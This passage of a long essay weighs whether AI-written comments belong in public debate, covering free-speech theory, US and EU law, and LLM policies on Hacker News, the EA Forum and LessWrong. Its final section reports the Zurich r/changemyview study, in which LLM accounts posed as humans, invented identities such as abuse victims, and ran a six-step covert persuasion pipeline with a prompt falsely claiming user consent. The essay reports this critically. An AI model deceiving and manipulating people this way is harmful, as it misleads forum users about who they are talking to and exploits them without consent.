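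Alexander Meiklejohn, an American philosopher, made the listener's case for free speech in *Free Speech and Its Relation to Self-Government* (1948). His model is the town meeting, where citizens make decisions together and a moderator keeps order. The meeting doesn't have to give everyone a turn, but its purpose requires that "everything worth saying shall be said", because citizens who vote without hearing a relevant point vote badly. If an LLM is the only contributor to notice that the rent draft never defines "substantial renovation", and a moderator deletes its comment, the town votes without knowing about the omission.

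An AI-written contribution can be useful even if any citizen could have asked a chatbot for the same point, because the citizens who most need it would never have thought to ask.

Part of Mill's argument counts against LLMs, however. He thought that people should hear opposing arguments from those who believe them and do their utmost for them, whereas an LLM will make the best case it can for whichever side the prompt names. Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023) quote Mill's passage in a footnote to *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* and answer that it is no basis for denying free speech protection to a devil's advocate, or to an impartial recounter of other people's claims, "human or algorithmic". This fits Mill's recommendation, a little further on, that where an important truth has no real opponents, people should imagine some and supply them with the best arguments a skilful devil's advocate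 could devise. On Mill's view, then, an LLM is a poor substitute for a committed opponent but much better than no opponent.

Meiklejohn also limited repetition in his town meeting. If twenty citizens belong to one party and one of them has read out an argument they all approve, he thought it would be absurd for the other nineteen to insist on reading it again. A moderator who follows him would admit an LLM's new point but refuse its thousandth variation on an old one, and would treat a trade association's members the same way. This test still judges only content, but it requires someone to notice when two differently worded comments make the same point.

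In the United States, the listener's interest has become part of a legal dispute over whether the First Amendment, which bars the government from abridging freedom of speech, protects AI output. Volokh and colleagues consider three grounds for protection. They find the rights of the companies that build the models hard to assess, since nobody at the company may have foreseen or even seen a particular sentence. They think the strongest ground is the right of users to receive information. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the Post Office held back foreign communist propaganda until the addressee asked for it. The sender could be a foreign government, so the Court relied on the addressee's rights. Courts have held that the dead have no constitutional rights, yet readers plainly have a protected interest in Aristotle and Machiavelli. Volokh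 and colleagues conclude that if a state restricted AI output that criticised the government, it would wrong readers just as it would by banning a dead author.

The remaining argument for judging only the content rests on the user's own right to speak. People use LLMs to draft, fill gaps and do research, much as a bystander uses a video camera to record the police. Courts have protected such recording because it leads to further speech. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, defends a similar conclusion, arguing that a legal regime that treats AI output as speech is clearly better than one in which the government decides what a model may generate.

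Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025), in *Intentionally Unintentional*, deny that AI output is speech at all. In 1969 the Supreme Court protected students who wore black armbands to protest the Vietnam War, because the students meant something by them. On this view, a model's output is more like scraps of black cloth on a factory floor, which express nothing. They argue that without intention there is no speech, so a law restricting AI output cannot infringe listeners' rights. Salib (2024) also denies that AI outputs are protected speech, and describes how scholars who disagree are divided over whose speech it would be. Some suggest that nothing in current law rules out rights for sufficiently complex AIs themselves, while others attribute the speech to the programmers.

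Atkinson and colleagues concede that a person who uses a model's output to tell others something communicates intentionally, and that the First Amendment protects that use. So a tenant who posts an LLM's words as their own is protected under either theory. The theories give different results for text that no person adopts as their own, such as posts by an AI agent that runs its own account.

Part of their case now looks weak. They hold that generative models cannot make significant innovations or offer ideas beyond their training, and so add nothing to the marketplace of ideas. But the Unique Games proof rests on a construction that Moshkovitz called completely new. This doesn't refute the argument from intention, since a system may produce a novel proof without meaning anything by it. But a listener who wants to learn something doesn't need the author to have meant it. Their warning that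 a tsunami of information doesn't help discussion is harder to answer, and better models would make the problem worse.

US courts have yet to settle the question. By July 2026, one prominent case, against the chatbot company Character.AI, had ended in a settlement, and another, against OpenAI, was at an early stage, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* (2026). *A New Frontier for an International Right with No Frontiers* (Aswad, 2026) considers the question under international law. The text of that law supports the listener's claim more clearly, because the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights expressly protects the freedom to receive information as well as to impart it.

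The legal argument would not force Hacker News to admit machines, because the First Amendment restrains governments and leaves private forums free to choose their contributors. The reason behind the right still applies to a private forum, but the forum's owners can weigh it against their wish for human company.

### Tools that people already accept

The critic of Hacker News's rule points out that commenters already use calculators, search engines, spell-checkers and reference books, and may ask a friend to proofread. Officials accept form letters, and politicians deliver speeches that others wrote. Google has put its Gemini models into Google Translate, so a person who only wants a translation may now use an LLM without choosing to. On this argument, a rule that singles out LLMs draws an arbitrary line, because everyone already uses some degree of help.

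Pseudonymous writing is the best historical precedent for judging only the content. Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay signed *The Federalist*, their 1787–88 newspaper essays supporting the US Constitution, as "Publius". In the first essay, Hamilton told readers that his motives would stay private, but that his arguments "will be open to all, and may be judged of by all."

Every item on this list, however, involves a person who holds the view expressed or answers for it. Publius was three men who wanted the Constitution ratified, and Hamilton promised to offer his arguments in a spirit that would not disgrace the truth. A politician answers for a ghostwritten speech, and someone who signs a form letter agrees with it. The comparison therefore works well for AI-assisted comments and for AI-written ones that somebody has read and adopted, but it gives little support to accounts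 that an AI runs autonomously. Nobody would have compared such an account to a spell-checker without the intermediate cases.

The critic also relies on the lack of a clear boundary, since no particular edit turns an AI-assisted comment into an AI-written one. In the philosophical puzzle of the heap, removing one grain never turns a heap of sand into something else, yet a single grain is not a heap. The unclear cases don't show that a pasted chatbot answer is no different from a corrected spelling, just as the puzzle doesn't show that a heap is no different from a grain.

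A content test would also be vague. The critic says the real problem is low-effort content and wants Hacker News to target quality directly, but moderators have no sharper definition of a low-effort comment than of an AI-edited one. Hacker News accepts this vagueness throughout its guidelines. When a user suggested adding a note that the rules are fuzzy, dang said he expected most people to ignore it, whereas a specific case at least gives him a chance to explain.

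How much a rule's vagueness matters depends on what happens to people judged to have broken it. US courts can strike down a criminal law for vagueness, because a citizen who cannot tell what it forbids risks prison. On a discussion site the usual penalty is a deleted comment, and the writer can ask why. Volokh and colleagues expect "murky line-drawing" if legal protection turns on the degree of human involvement. That would be a serious problem in a courtroom, and also in a consultation, where an official who misjudges a resident's letter may silence that resident on the one occasion when the city asks. The vague boundary is therefore a much stronger argument against strict rules with heavy penalties than against a guideline that a moderator applies with some tact. Whether a moderator can tell which comments fall under the rule is a separate problem.

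### Who gets a voice

A provenance test burdens some people more than others. The critic describes engineers who think brilliantly but write English with difficulty, and argues that the ban privileges native speakers. Native speakers on an English-language site don't have to choose between using their own words and writing well. BeetleB, another opponent of the ban, sometimes dictates comments when health problems make typing hard. Someone who works two jobs and left school early may know more about damp flats than anyone in the planning office, yet be unable to write the page of orderly prose that planners take seriously. An LLM can write that page from five minutes of speech.

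Some who make this case suspect that the resistance comes from people who write well and enjoy the status it brings. That may be unfair, and dismissing the objection on those grounds would mean judging it by its source, but readers do reward style. Teever, a Hacker News user, imagined a service that used a model trained on dang's posts to rewrite anyone's comments in dang's style. Teever bet that the rewritten comments would be better received than the originals. dang very much hoped this was untrue, and guessed that the community would eventually learn to spot the style.

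dang's own experience is that non-native speakers "nearly always do just fine" in their own English. He is well placed to judge, but he sees only the people who posted. Those who gave up on the comment, or never opened an account, do not appear in his sample. On the other side, some second-language writers oppose AI help for people like themselves, since they became fluent by writing awkwardly in public for years. That is good advice for someone who wants to learn English. It is less use to a tenant whose consultation closes on Friday.

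The evidence on both sides is mostly individual experience. It shows that AI help matters a great deal to some writers, but not how many new people it brings into a discussion or whether officials and other readers then give them more weight.

People also take a risk when they rely on help they cannot check. A person who reads little English may not notice that the LLM has turned "I am worried about the cap" into "I oppose the cap". Translating the result back would catch that mistake, though not every change of emphasis. LLMs also help the well-resourced. A landlords' association that already employs a lawyer can now answer every tenant individually, so making writing easier for everyone may not narrow the gap between landlords and tenants.

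A more serious problem with the argument is that it doesn't require a content test. A forum can welcome second-language writers by allowing AI editing and translation while still refusing comments from accounts with no person behind them. Atkinson and colleagues make a legal version of this point, arguing that nobody has a right to the best available means of producing speech, any more than to a laptop. A forum that cares about fairness may want to be more generous than the law requires, but it can do that for people without accepting comments from machines.

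Another proposal would have AI systems speak for interests that nobody in the forum represents, such as those of people who will be looking for a flat in the city twenty years from now. In *Should Trees Have Standing?* (1972), the legal scholar Christopher Stone similarly proposed that courts appoint human guardians to speak for rivers and forests. A judge can question a guardian and replace a bad one, but future tenants cannot correct an LLM that speaks for them, and two prompts could produce opposite views on the rent cap. This matters less under a content test, because the forum need not accept that the LLM represents anybody. It can treat the comment as a list of effects that present residents may have overlooked, and check them one by one.

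### An official duty to consider the substance

The Supreme Court held in *Minnesota State Board for Community Colleges v. Knight* (1984) that the Constitution, including the First Amendment, does not oblige policymakers to listen to the public when they make policy. Federal agencies do have a duty to consider public comments, under a statute, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. An agency that proposes a rule must generally let "interested persons" submit written data, views or arguments, and must consider the relevant matter they present before it adopts the rule. In *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), the Supreme Court described this as a duty to "consider and respond to significant comments". If an agency ignores a significant objection, a court may set the rule aside.

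Marcum and Paine (2026), former federal officials who had to read and answer comments themselves, note in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that the Act does not require agencies to consider how many comments arrive. They say it focuses on the substance of the distinct arguments. In their experience, a high total may roughly indicate support or opposition while hiding the few comments that could improve the rule.

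The duty of US federal agencies to respond to public comments under the Administrative Procedure Act comes close to a content test. If a comment shows that a draft rule leaves a key term undefined, officials have to answer the point, whether or not the author is well known. It is not a pure content test, because the Act invites comments from "interested persons", and Congress had no reason in 1946 to consider whether an agency must answer a comment that no person sent. A cautious official will still answer a sound objection from a doubtful source, since a real commenter may have made the same one and a court will look at whether the agency answered it.

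The practice also shows how much work a content test takes. Marcum and Paine counted the published comments on rulemaking at regulations.gov, a website that more than 200 agencies use. The yearly average was about 46,000 from 2000 to 2007, 279,000 from 2008 to 2015, and 1.52 million from 2016 to 2025. At three minutes each, reading 1.52 million comments would take 76,000 hours, the full working time of about 38 people. If one comment in twenty makes a claim that takes an hour to check, checking those claims would take another 76,000 hours.

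A small number of proposals attract enormous organised responses, and Marcum and Paine found that this is happening more often. Officials can deal with ten thousand copies of a form letter by reading one, but ten thousand LLM variations are harder to handle because any of them might contain a new point that a court will later ask about. An opponent of a rule could exploit the duty to consider comments by sending so many plausible objections that the agency falls behind. In October 2026, the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises agencies on procedure, asked the public how agencies should process comments.

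Suppose the tenant wrote on an online forum only that a coat of paint might qualify, and an LLM replies with three fluent paragraphs against the claim that every renovation is a pretext. A volunteer has to go back to the original comment to see that the reply misses its point. A rule excluding AI-written comments is unfair to the occasional good one, but it lets moderators skip this work.

Supporters of a content test can reduce the burden on readers without asking who wrote what. A forum may require a source and page number for every factual claim, so that the contributor has to find the passage. It may also limit length, and an agency may ask commenters to name the clause they object to. These requirements are hardest on the people the access argument was meant to help, although an LLM could help them comply.

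The other remedy is to let machines read as well. The UK government has used an AI tool to sort consultation responses. In usefulposter's thread about Hacker News's ban, one user wanted the site to have an official bot like the one on the Reddit community r/ClaudeAI, which summarises discussions as they grow. An LLM could also look up section 4 of the rent draft and report in seconds whether a comment describes it correctly. But officials who rely on its report do so because they have no time to check for themselves. Like the chess player with Deep Blue, they accept the verdict because of how the system works and how often it has been right.

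## Middle positions: disclosure, separate passages and a responsible human

A forum that uses a provenance test or a content test decides for all its readers whether a comment stays. Three compromises leave more of the decision to other people. Some forums label AI-written text and let readers choose whether to read it. LessWrong requires authors to put such text in separate passages, so that everything outside them is meant to be a person's own wording. A rule of adoption allows any wording as long as the person who posts it takes responsibility for every sentence.

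### Labels and the reader's choice

Tremlett and Francis, who published the EA Forum's policy on 7 May 2026, chose disclosure after rejecting two simpler options. The "authoritarian" option was to find a good detector (software that estimates whether a text is AI-written) and take every post with generated text off the front page. They objected that some writers find LLMs very helpful for communicating their ideas, and that some readers don't mind the result. The "laissez-faire" option was to allow everything and leave users to vote down bad posts. Tremlett had seen many posts that looked worth reading but contained no ideas, or a couple of bullet points' worth surrounded by repetition. Voters discover this only after spending time on the post. Under the "liberal" policy Tremlett and Francis chose, moderators make poor posts less visible, authors disclose their use of LLMs, and readers decide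 for themselves.

In the discussion of the policy, Nick Laing, who wanted the words under a person's name to be their own, gave another reason for disclosure. He argued that votes can sort good research from bad because readers can judge whether an argument is good, but readers can't tell whose words they are reading unless the author says so.

At first authors wrote the disclosure by hand at the top of the post. One reader complained that an essay's first line should draw people in. Tremlett replied that the notice was for readers, and that halfway down would be too late to save them time. Over the next two months a worse problem appeared. People who had not used AI, or had used it only for research, wrote disclosures they didn't need, and a commenter thought the default warning box was scaring them into it. Meanwhile, some low-effort AI-written posts opened with a notice claiming that the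 author had substantially edited and endorsed the text.

Both mistakes make labels less useful. Suppose 30 of 100 posts are AI-written, candid authors label 10 of them, and nervous authors label 10 human-written posts. A reader who skips every labelled post avoids 10 AI-written posts but still sees the other 20, and misses 10 human-written ones. The 20 unlabelled AI-written posts are also likely to be the worst of the 30, because their authors were the least candid.

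The moderators had been checking doubtful cases with a detector called Pangram and found it "remarkably accurate". On 3 July they began using it to assign the labels. The software now scans each post and puts it in one of four bands. The moderators made the bands broad so that they don't have to rely on an exact score, and they set the boundaries expecting to miss some posts with a little AI writing. Authors can save a draft to see which label it will get, and they can dispute the label with the moderators. Comments get no label.

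This solves the problem of authors who mislead readers, to the extent that the detector is accurate, but it also changes what a label means. An author who writes a disclosure can describe what they checked and can lose credibility if it is false, whereas a detector's score measures only wording. The policy recommends co-writing a post with an LLM over several rounds, if the result is good, and discourages posting an unedited essay that an LLM wrote from bullet points. Both posts could get the label "Mostly AI-written", although the first author has thought about every paragraph and the second may not have read them.

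Labels largely satisfy people who favour a content test, because the forum doesn't remove an argument merely for being machine-written. They also keep readers who want human company from being misled about whose words they are reading. But many readers will skip a post because of its label and miss any good argument in it. Whether people who do read a labelled argument find it less convincing is a separate empirical question. Labels don't reduce the number of posts either, so a front page can still fill up with text that took little effort. And the EA Forum doesn't label comments, so Laing, who wants to know whose words he is reading, gets no help in the discussion under a post, where he has most reason to care.

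### Keeping the machine's passages apart

LessWrong's previous rules, *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* (March 2025), barred first-time writers from using any AI-written text. Established users could use it if they added significant value, met a high quality standard and vouched for everything they included. The moderators suggested spending at least a minute on every 50 words. At that rate, a 1,000-word post takes at least 20 minutes, five times as long as it takes to read at 250 words a minute. Authors also had to leave out anything they had not verified or did not understand, and avoid the stereotypical style of an AI assistant.

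The condition about style turned these rules into a ban. A moderator can easily tell that a post sounds like a chatbot, but not how long its author spent on it or which facts they checked. A cautious author therefore had to reword the text until little of the LLM's version was left. The moderators admitted in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* that they had enforced a "de-facto ban", fairly consistently on new users and very inconsistently on existing ones.

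Since March 2026, authors have had to put "LLM output" in special blocks. The header of each block names the model, and the text inside appears in a different typeface. LLM output includes anything that an LLM drafted or substantially revised, but not light edits or code. Authors must also put language borrowed from an LLM in a block, which alarmed a commenter who picks up useful terms from conversations with models. A moderator explained that the rule applied to whole phrases, not terms or concepts.

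A detector checks the text outside the blocks, and the site automatically rejects a post that scores above a threshold. The site now applies this rule to established users much as it does to newcomers, and the moderators said they would also lower the threshold. Because the detector ignores text inside the blocks, an established user may fill a post with blocks of LLM output if they are confident that people want to read it, but a newcomer who does so will probably be turned away.

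The moderators wanted blocks instead of one label for the whole post because of the testimony argument. Neel Nanda, the researcher who dictates his drafts, had proposed a tag with several degrees of LLM involvement. The moderators replied that a label such as "50% AI written" hardly helps, because LessWrong posts are full of remarks like "I was surprised by X", and readers need to know whether anybody was surprised. They added that presenting someone else's text as your own misinforms readers about what you believe. If a reader asks why you are so confident of a claim, you may have to answer that you didn't write the sentence and, on rereading it, aren't confident at all. The moderators think LLM editing often has the same effect, because a model adds qualifiers and swaps words without the author noticing.

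Nanda objected to the stigma. As he read the rule, he would have had to label several of his popular posts, and he thought readers would take the block to mean "this is LLM slop which you should ignore". He said that in practice he would have broken the rule or published elsewhere. The moderators reassured him that his posts were fine, and one added that all four had scored 0.0 on the detector. This resolved his case but left the rule's meaning unclear, since the written definition had seemed to him to cover exactly what he did. An author in his position finds out whether the rule covers a post by asking a moderator or by passing the detector.

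People who write with a model had a different complaint. One commenter pointed out that good co-written text almost never divides into human blocks and AI blocks, because the person and the model work on the same sentences. A moderator agreed that the feature didn't fit such cases neatly, but thought that more categories would make the system harder to understand. For now, an author can put a mixed passage in a block labelled "LLM+Human". The reader then knows only that the passage is a mixture, which was the moderators' objection to using a percentage.

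The design of the blocks involves a similar trade-off, because a faint mark often fails to inform readers and a prominent one gives authors a reason to hide their use of an LLM. The moderators deliberately made the blocks faint, since authors would avoid a block that looked like a warning. Several readers could not tell where the LLM's text ended, and one thought that only the first paragraph of a longer block was the LLM's. Another moderator wanted blocks to look like quotations, so that nobody skimming would mistake them for the author's own words.

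When the separation works, it protects testimony better than a label on the whole post, because readers can take "I" at face value outside the blocks and still use a checkable argument inside them. But blocks only show where the wording came from, and false claims can enter a post in other ways. Commenters brought up a post on solar storms that LessWrong had promoted. Its author had used LLMs in the research, and an expert judged its plasma physics mostly wrong. The moderator who had promoted it later conceded that it contained more errors than he would have wanted, though he still thought its main thesis was sound.

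### Answering for every sentence

Adopting a text means answering for each sentence as if you had written it, whoever chose the words. Nanda suggested letting authors declare that they have done this. LessWrong already applies much the same idea to AI agents. An agent may co-write and submit a post, but the primary author must be a person with an existing account who has put substantial thought into the post and vouches for it. The one exception is for an agent that has information that is not widely known and holds a considered belief that publishing it would substantially improve humanity's prospects.

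Adoption, like the case for exclusion, requires somebody to stand behind a claim, but it doesn't require that person to have chosen the words. A tenant who adopts an LLM's letter can produce the lease, answer the owner's questions and admit a mistake. Defenders of the content test lose little, because a good point from an LLM can still be considered if one person is willing to check it and stand behind it.

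To adopt a text honestly, you have to read it, understand it, believe it and be ready to defend it. This is harder than it sounds, because people approve a sentence if nothing in it strikes them as wrong, but they need some reason of their own to write it. Suppose an LLM adds "Many of my neighbours have faced the same increase" to the tenant's letter, and the tenant finds it plausible and leaves it in. If they had written the letter alone, they probably would never have thought of the sentence, or would have thought about which neighbours they meant and how many there were.

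The LessWrong moderators doubt that people can judge whether they really stand behind a text. The reply to Nanda's declaration was "I basically don't trust people to correctly make this call", especially as LLMs become more persuasive. A moderator said that he applied roughly this standard in practice, but had been surprised by how badly people assessed whether they met it. He had hoped that only newcomers had this problem, but he thought that users with a good reputation on the site also made too many such mistakes, though fewer. His solution was to let people with heavily edited posts ask the moderators for a second opinion before publishing, and skip the blocks if they got permission. In a discussion under the *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong*, a user thought that only a post's value should matter. Someone replied with another reason for doubt, that people who can't write well usually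 can't discern well either.

One author's experience supports the moderators. The author dictated drafts, had Anthropic's Claude clean up the transcripts, edited the results by hand, and had not noticed Claude adding or dropping any points. With two-thirds of a long series finished, the author was dismayed at having to put it all in blocks. The author later reported that the transcripts were "basically useless" and was rewriting everything by hand. The author mostly blamed the dictation, which was too thin for readers who didn't already know the subject. Someone who did know it had read the drafts and found nothing missing.

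That is a single case, and the moderators' impression comes from reading a daily stream of poor submissions. Authors who use LLMs well may produce text that nobody suspects, so moderators would undercount them. One commenter also asked why the policy mattered if the moderators didn't trust their users. The question is partly fair, because authors also have to judge their own use of LLMs when they decide whether a passage belongs in a block. However, software can catch some misplaced text but can't measure whether somebody believes a sentence.

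A forum can still enforce adoption after a text is posted by asking the poster questions about it. A poster who cannot explain a sentence, or who blames the LLM for it, has not adopted the text, and other users can remember that. This works where people keep the same account for years, but it does little to someone who uses a throwaway account or answers only one consultation.

Adoption is the kindest compromise for people who need help with writing. But Laing would still not be reading a person's own words, and Hacker News would not have the human conversation its moderators want to protect. The rule also does not stop one person from skimming and adopting fifty comments a day, unless the forum limits how often people can post.

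### The European duty to disclose

The consolidated wording of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's *Article 50*, requires "deployers" to disclose that a text is AI-generated or AI-manipulated if they publish it "with the purpose of informing the public on matters of public interest". Deployers are people or organisations that use an AI system under their own authority, other than for private purposes. Apart from certain uses in law enforcement, they are exempt only if the text has undergone "human review or editorial control" and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

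The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the AI Act, came into force six days earlier and postponed several other deadlines, including those for high-risk systems, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). It did not postpone this one. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the only grace period in Article 50 was for a separate duty, which requires companies that supply AI systems to build machine-readable marks into their systems' output. For systems already on the market, that period ended on 2 December. Texts published before 2 August need no label, but a text generated before that date and published later does.

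For the exemption to apply, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) require someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement to examine the substance of the text deliberately and check its facts. Correcting the spelling or giving quick approval is not enough. The exemption lapses if an AI system changes the substance after an editor has signed off. The responsible person or body should also publish its identity and contact details. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. They do address some of the LessWrong moderators' worries, because the Commission doesn't accept an author's sense of having endorsed a text as sufficient.

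The duty applies to few of the people who take part in public debate. It does not cover a private citizen who posts an AI-written argument about the rent cap, because they are not a deployer, or an email to a councillor, because it is not a publication. It does cover a landlords' association that puts an AI-written briefing on its website, and a breach could bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (or whichever is lower, for small and medium-sized firms). A forum that only hosts other people's comments is not responsible for labelling them, though the Commission encourages it to preserve any labels they carry. Another paragraph of Article 50 covers accounts that an AI runs by itself, and requires suppliers to design interactive systems so that people know they are dealing with AI. The Commission includes social media bots here, and wants AI agents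 to disclose on whose behalf they are acting.

In Europe, therefore, a newspaper article on a housing bill may carry no label even if an LLM wrote every word. The law aims to ensure that someone checked the article and will answer for it. This is mainly what the testimony argument requires, but it doesn't address the concern of readers who mind that a machine chose the words.

### Three cases

Three invented contributions to the rent debate show how much these rules differ. One person asks a chatbot whether rent caps reduce building and pastes the answer without reading it closely. A tenant writing in a second language drafts a comment, has an LLM rework most of the sentences, and checks that the meaning hasn't changed. A third person records half an hour of speech on a phone, has an LLM turn it into orderly prose that keeps most of the phrasing, and corrects the result. The table treats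 all three as full posts, because the EA Forum doesn't label comments, and assumes that the detectors work. The last column applies only if an organisation publishes the text, because the AI Act doesn't require private individuals to disclose.

| | EA Forum: labels | LessWrong: blocks | Adoption | AI Act, for an organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted chatbot answer | Label: almost entirely AI-written | Block required; rejection if posted outside one | Not acceptable, because nobody stands behind it | Disclosure required |
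| Second-language writer's polished comment | Probably a label, depending on the score | Block required, because the LLM revised it substantially | Acceptable without a mark | No disclosure after a competent review |
| Dictated and cleaned-up post | Perhaps no label, depending on the score | No block if the clean-up was light | Acceptable without a mark | No disclosure after a competent review |

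None of these forums would let the pasted answer pass as the poster's own work. Their rules disagree most about the second-language writer. Under adoption, she has met every requirement. On LessWrong, her comment goes into the same kind of block as the pasted answer, and readers who skip those blocks will miss it. She would need no block if the LLM had only corrected her grammar, so LessWrong's rule is hardest on the writers who need the most help. The EA Forum's moderators suggest that a writer in her position add a note saying that an LLM redrafted the post, which at least lets her say that the ideas are hers.

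The dictated post does better than the tenant's on LessWrong because only the dictated post kept its author's phrasing. The difference has little to do with effort or honesty, since both authors supplied all the ideas and checked the result. If the speaker had given the LLM rough notes and let it write the paragraphs, LessWrong would require a block on that post too.

Small changes to the example of the pasted answer reveal a deeper disagreement. If the person who pasted it spends an hour checking every claim, finds them all correct and is ready to defend them, the EA Forum's label and LessWrong's block still apply because the text is the same. Under adoption the text becomes acceptable, and an organisation that had reviewed it this carefully could publish it in the EU without a label. If someone else instead rewrites the chatbot's claims in their own words without checking any of them, the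 post gets no label on the EA Forum and needs no block on LessWrong, but adoption rules it out.

Labels and blocks therefore suit a forum whose members mainly want to hear one another's voices, while adoption suits a forum that mainly wants claims somebody will defend. A forum can also combine them by requiring people to answer for everything they post and to mark what an LLM worded. This addresses more of the worries about testimony and deception than either rule alone, but second-language writers who use an LLM for wording again face the stigma of a label.

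These rules are less useful in a government consultation. An official with 120,000 responses cannot question each sender to check that they understood their letter, and a label does not help the official judge whether an objection to the draft is sound. The rules also don't stop a person from honestly adopting a letter and then sending it under five hundred names.

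## The r/changemyview experiment

From November 2024 to March 2025, a team at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview from accounts that posed as ordinary users. The comments earned deltas far more often than human comments did, so a supporter of the content test can question whether removing them would have helped the forum. Many also described invented experiences, which supporters of exclusion warn about.

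### How the forum measures a changed mind

The forum had about 3.8 million members. Direct replies to a post must challenge some part of the poster's opinion, but replies further down the thread may agree with it. The poster can acknowledge a change of view by giving a delta to a comment at any level. *Can AI Change Your View?*, the extended abstract in which the Zurich team anonymously reported its results, includes a discussion started by someone who wanted higher pay for teachers of hard-to-staff subjects. Another user asked why schools shouldn't pay all teachers what their qualifications deserve. The poster called this a good argument and awarded a delta. The change a delta acknowledges may be small, and nobody checks later whether it lasted.

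The forum's moderators (CMV Mod Team, 2025) said in *META* that the rules do not allow undisclosed AI-generated content or bots. For text, this is a disclosure rule, since it leaves room for labelled comments. But their reasons go beyond disclosure. They called the forum "a decidedly human space" and said that people don't come there to discuss their views with AI, which is close to dang's reason for excluding generated comments from Hacker News.

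### From a post to a reply

The team built a system that handled each new post in six steps.

1. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with access to web search, discarded posts that nobody could answer without knowing about events after December 2023, because the models' training data might not cover them.
2. The system assigned each remaining post at random to one of three conditions, balancing them by topic and by how easy the post was to read. In the generic condition, the models saw only the post. In the personalised condition, they also received a profile of its author. In the "community aligned" condition, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the reply after extra training on comments that had won deltas.
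3. For the personalised condition only, an LLM read the author's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation.
4. The models drafted 16 replies. In the generic and personalised conditions, the team used a mixture of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B.
5. An LLM judged the drafts in a knockout tournament, so the winning draft had to survive four rounds.
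6. A semi-automated account posted the winner after a random delay, typically around 15 minutes and always between 10 minutes and three hours.

404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reproduces the profiling prompt, which told the model that the users had given informed consent, though they had not, and that it need not worry about ethics or privacy. A researcher reviewed every comment to keep out harmful content. The team's plan for the study, which the political scientist Munger quotes in *do not worry about ethical implications*, also required the reviewer to delete any comment that mentioned an AI had written it and to drop the post from the study.

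### The results and their weaknesses

The team commented on 1,061 posts and excluded those that were later deleted, which left 478. The table gives the share of comments that won a delta, with the 95% confidence interval. The last two columns rank each condition against individual users who had posted at least 30 comments in the year before the study. "Experts" are those users who had also won at least 30 deltas before that year.

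| | Delta rate | 95% interval | Percentile, all users | Percentile, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 0.180 | 0.13–0.25 | 99.4 | 98.2 |
| Generic | 0.168 | 0.12–0.23 | 98.7 | 96.5 |
| Community aligned | 0.090 | 0.05–0.14 | 88.9 | 75.4 |
| Human comments | 0.027 | 0.02–0.03 | – | – |

The personal profiles made little measurable difference, since the personalised and generic intervals are almost the same. The model that had learned from the forum's winning comments did about half as well as the others, but about three times as well as the human average.

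The comparison with humans is much weaker evidence than the word "experiment" suggests, because the team assigned posts at random only among the three AI conditions. For the human figure, it used ordinary direct replies to posts and counted a delta if the post's author awarded one anywhere in the discussion that followed. This counting rule favors the human commenters, but the average also includes every hurried remark, as well as late replies that the post's author may not have read. The team says its results held when it allowed for the time between post and comment, but gives no figures.

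Munger objects that the study controlled for neither truth nor effort. Few people will write as much as an LLM, and a story invented to win a particular argument may well be more persuasive than the truth. He therefore calls the 99th-percentile claim "completely meaningless". That goes too far, because a forum dealing with such accounts will face their full output, however little effort went into it, and the percentile ranks give some idea of how that output performs. But they don't show that a machine argues better than an honest person who tries equally hard.

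A more technical problem is that the team dropped 583 of the 1,061 posts (55%) because of something that happened after it had commented. If posters whose views hadn't changed were more likely to delete their posts, the remaining ones would overstate the AI's success. A rough calculation suggests that this doesn't explain the whole effect, though Munger thinks it could. If the three groups were about the same size, the 478 remaining posts produced about 70 deltas. Counting every discarded post as a failure gives 70/1,061, or 6.6%, which is still more than twice the human rate. The team's overall totals give a similar result. It told users that its comments had earned 137 deltas, and Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users* puts the number of comments at 1,783, which makes the rate 7.7%. So the AI probably did have an advantage,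 but its rate was closer to three times the human rate than six.

In the tournament, an LLM judge picked each comment as the best of 16 drafts, so the results describe a determined operator with some computing budget, which is the case the team wanted to study, rather than someone who asks a chatbot once and pastes the answer. The moderators complained that the team's use of several models for different tasks made it hard to know what had produced the result.

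No one knows how many of the participants were human, either. Alpert and Adams (2025), in *‘We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person’*, point out that the team had no control for bots and may have partly tested how well LLMs persuade other LLMs. Some of the comments presumed to be human may also have come from bots.

The team decided against publishing a full paper that would have let other researchers examine these problems. The general finding is still plausible, since *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found the same in controlled conversations. However, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) found that covert persuasion by a chatbot hardly changed people's views. The specific figures for r/changemyview rest on an eight-page abstract and about 70 deltas.

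### Invented witnesses

The moderators listed some of the people the accounts had pretended to be, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor who specialised in abuse, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital. In a discussion of sexual violence against men, one account described being abused at 15 by a 22-year-old woman and how the writer felt about it two decades later. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes another account that objected to setting men against women, saying "I work at a domestic violence shelter, and I've seen firsthand" the harm this does.

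Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, measured how common such claims were. They analysed 1,532 comments from 33 accounts, taken from an archive the moderators had released with Reddit's permission. The median comment was 226 words long. They used an LLM, Llama 3.3 70B, to label each comment's use of identity, its way of claiming authority and of agreeing or disagreeing, and its reliance on mental shortcuts such as judging how common something is from one vivid case.

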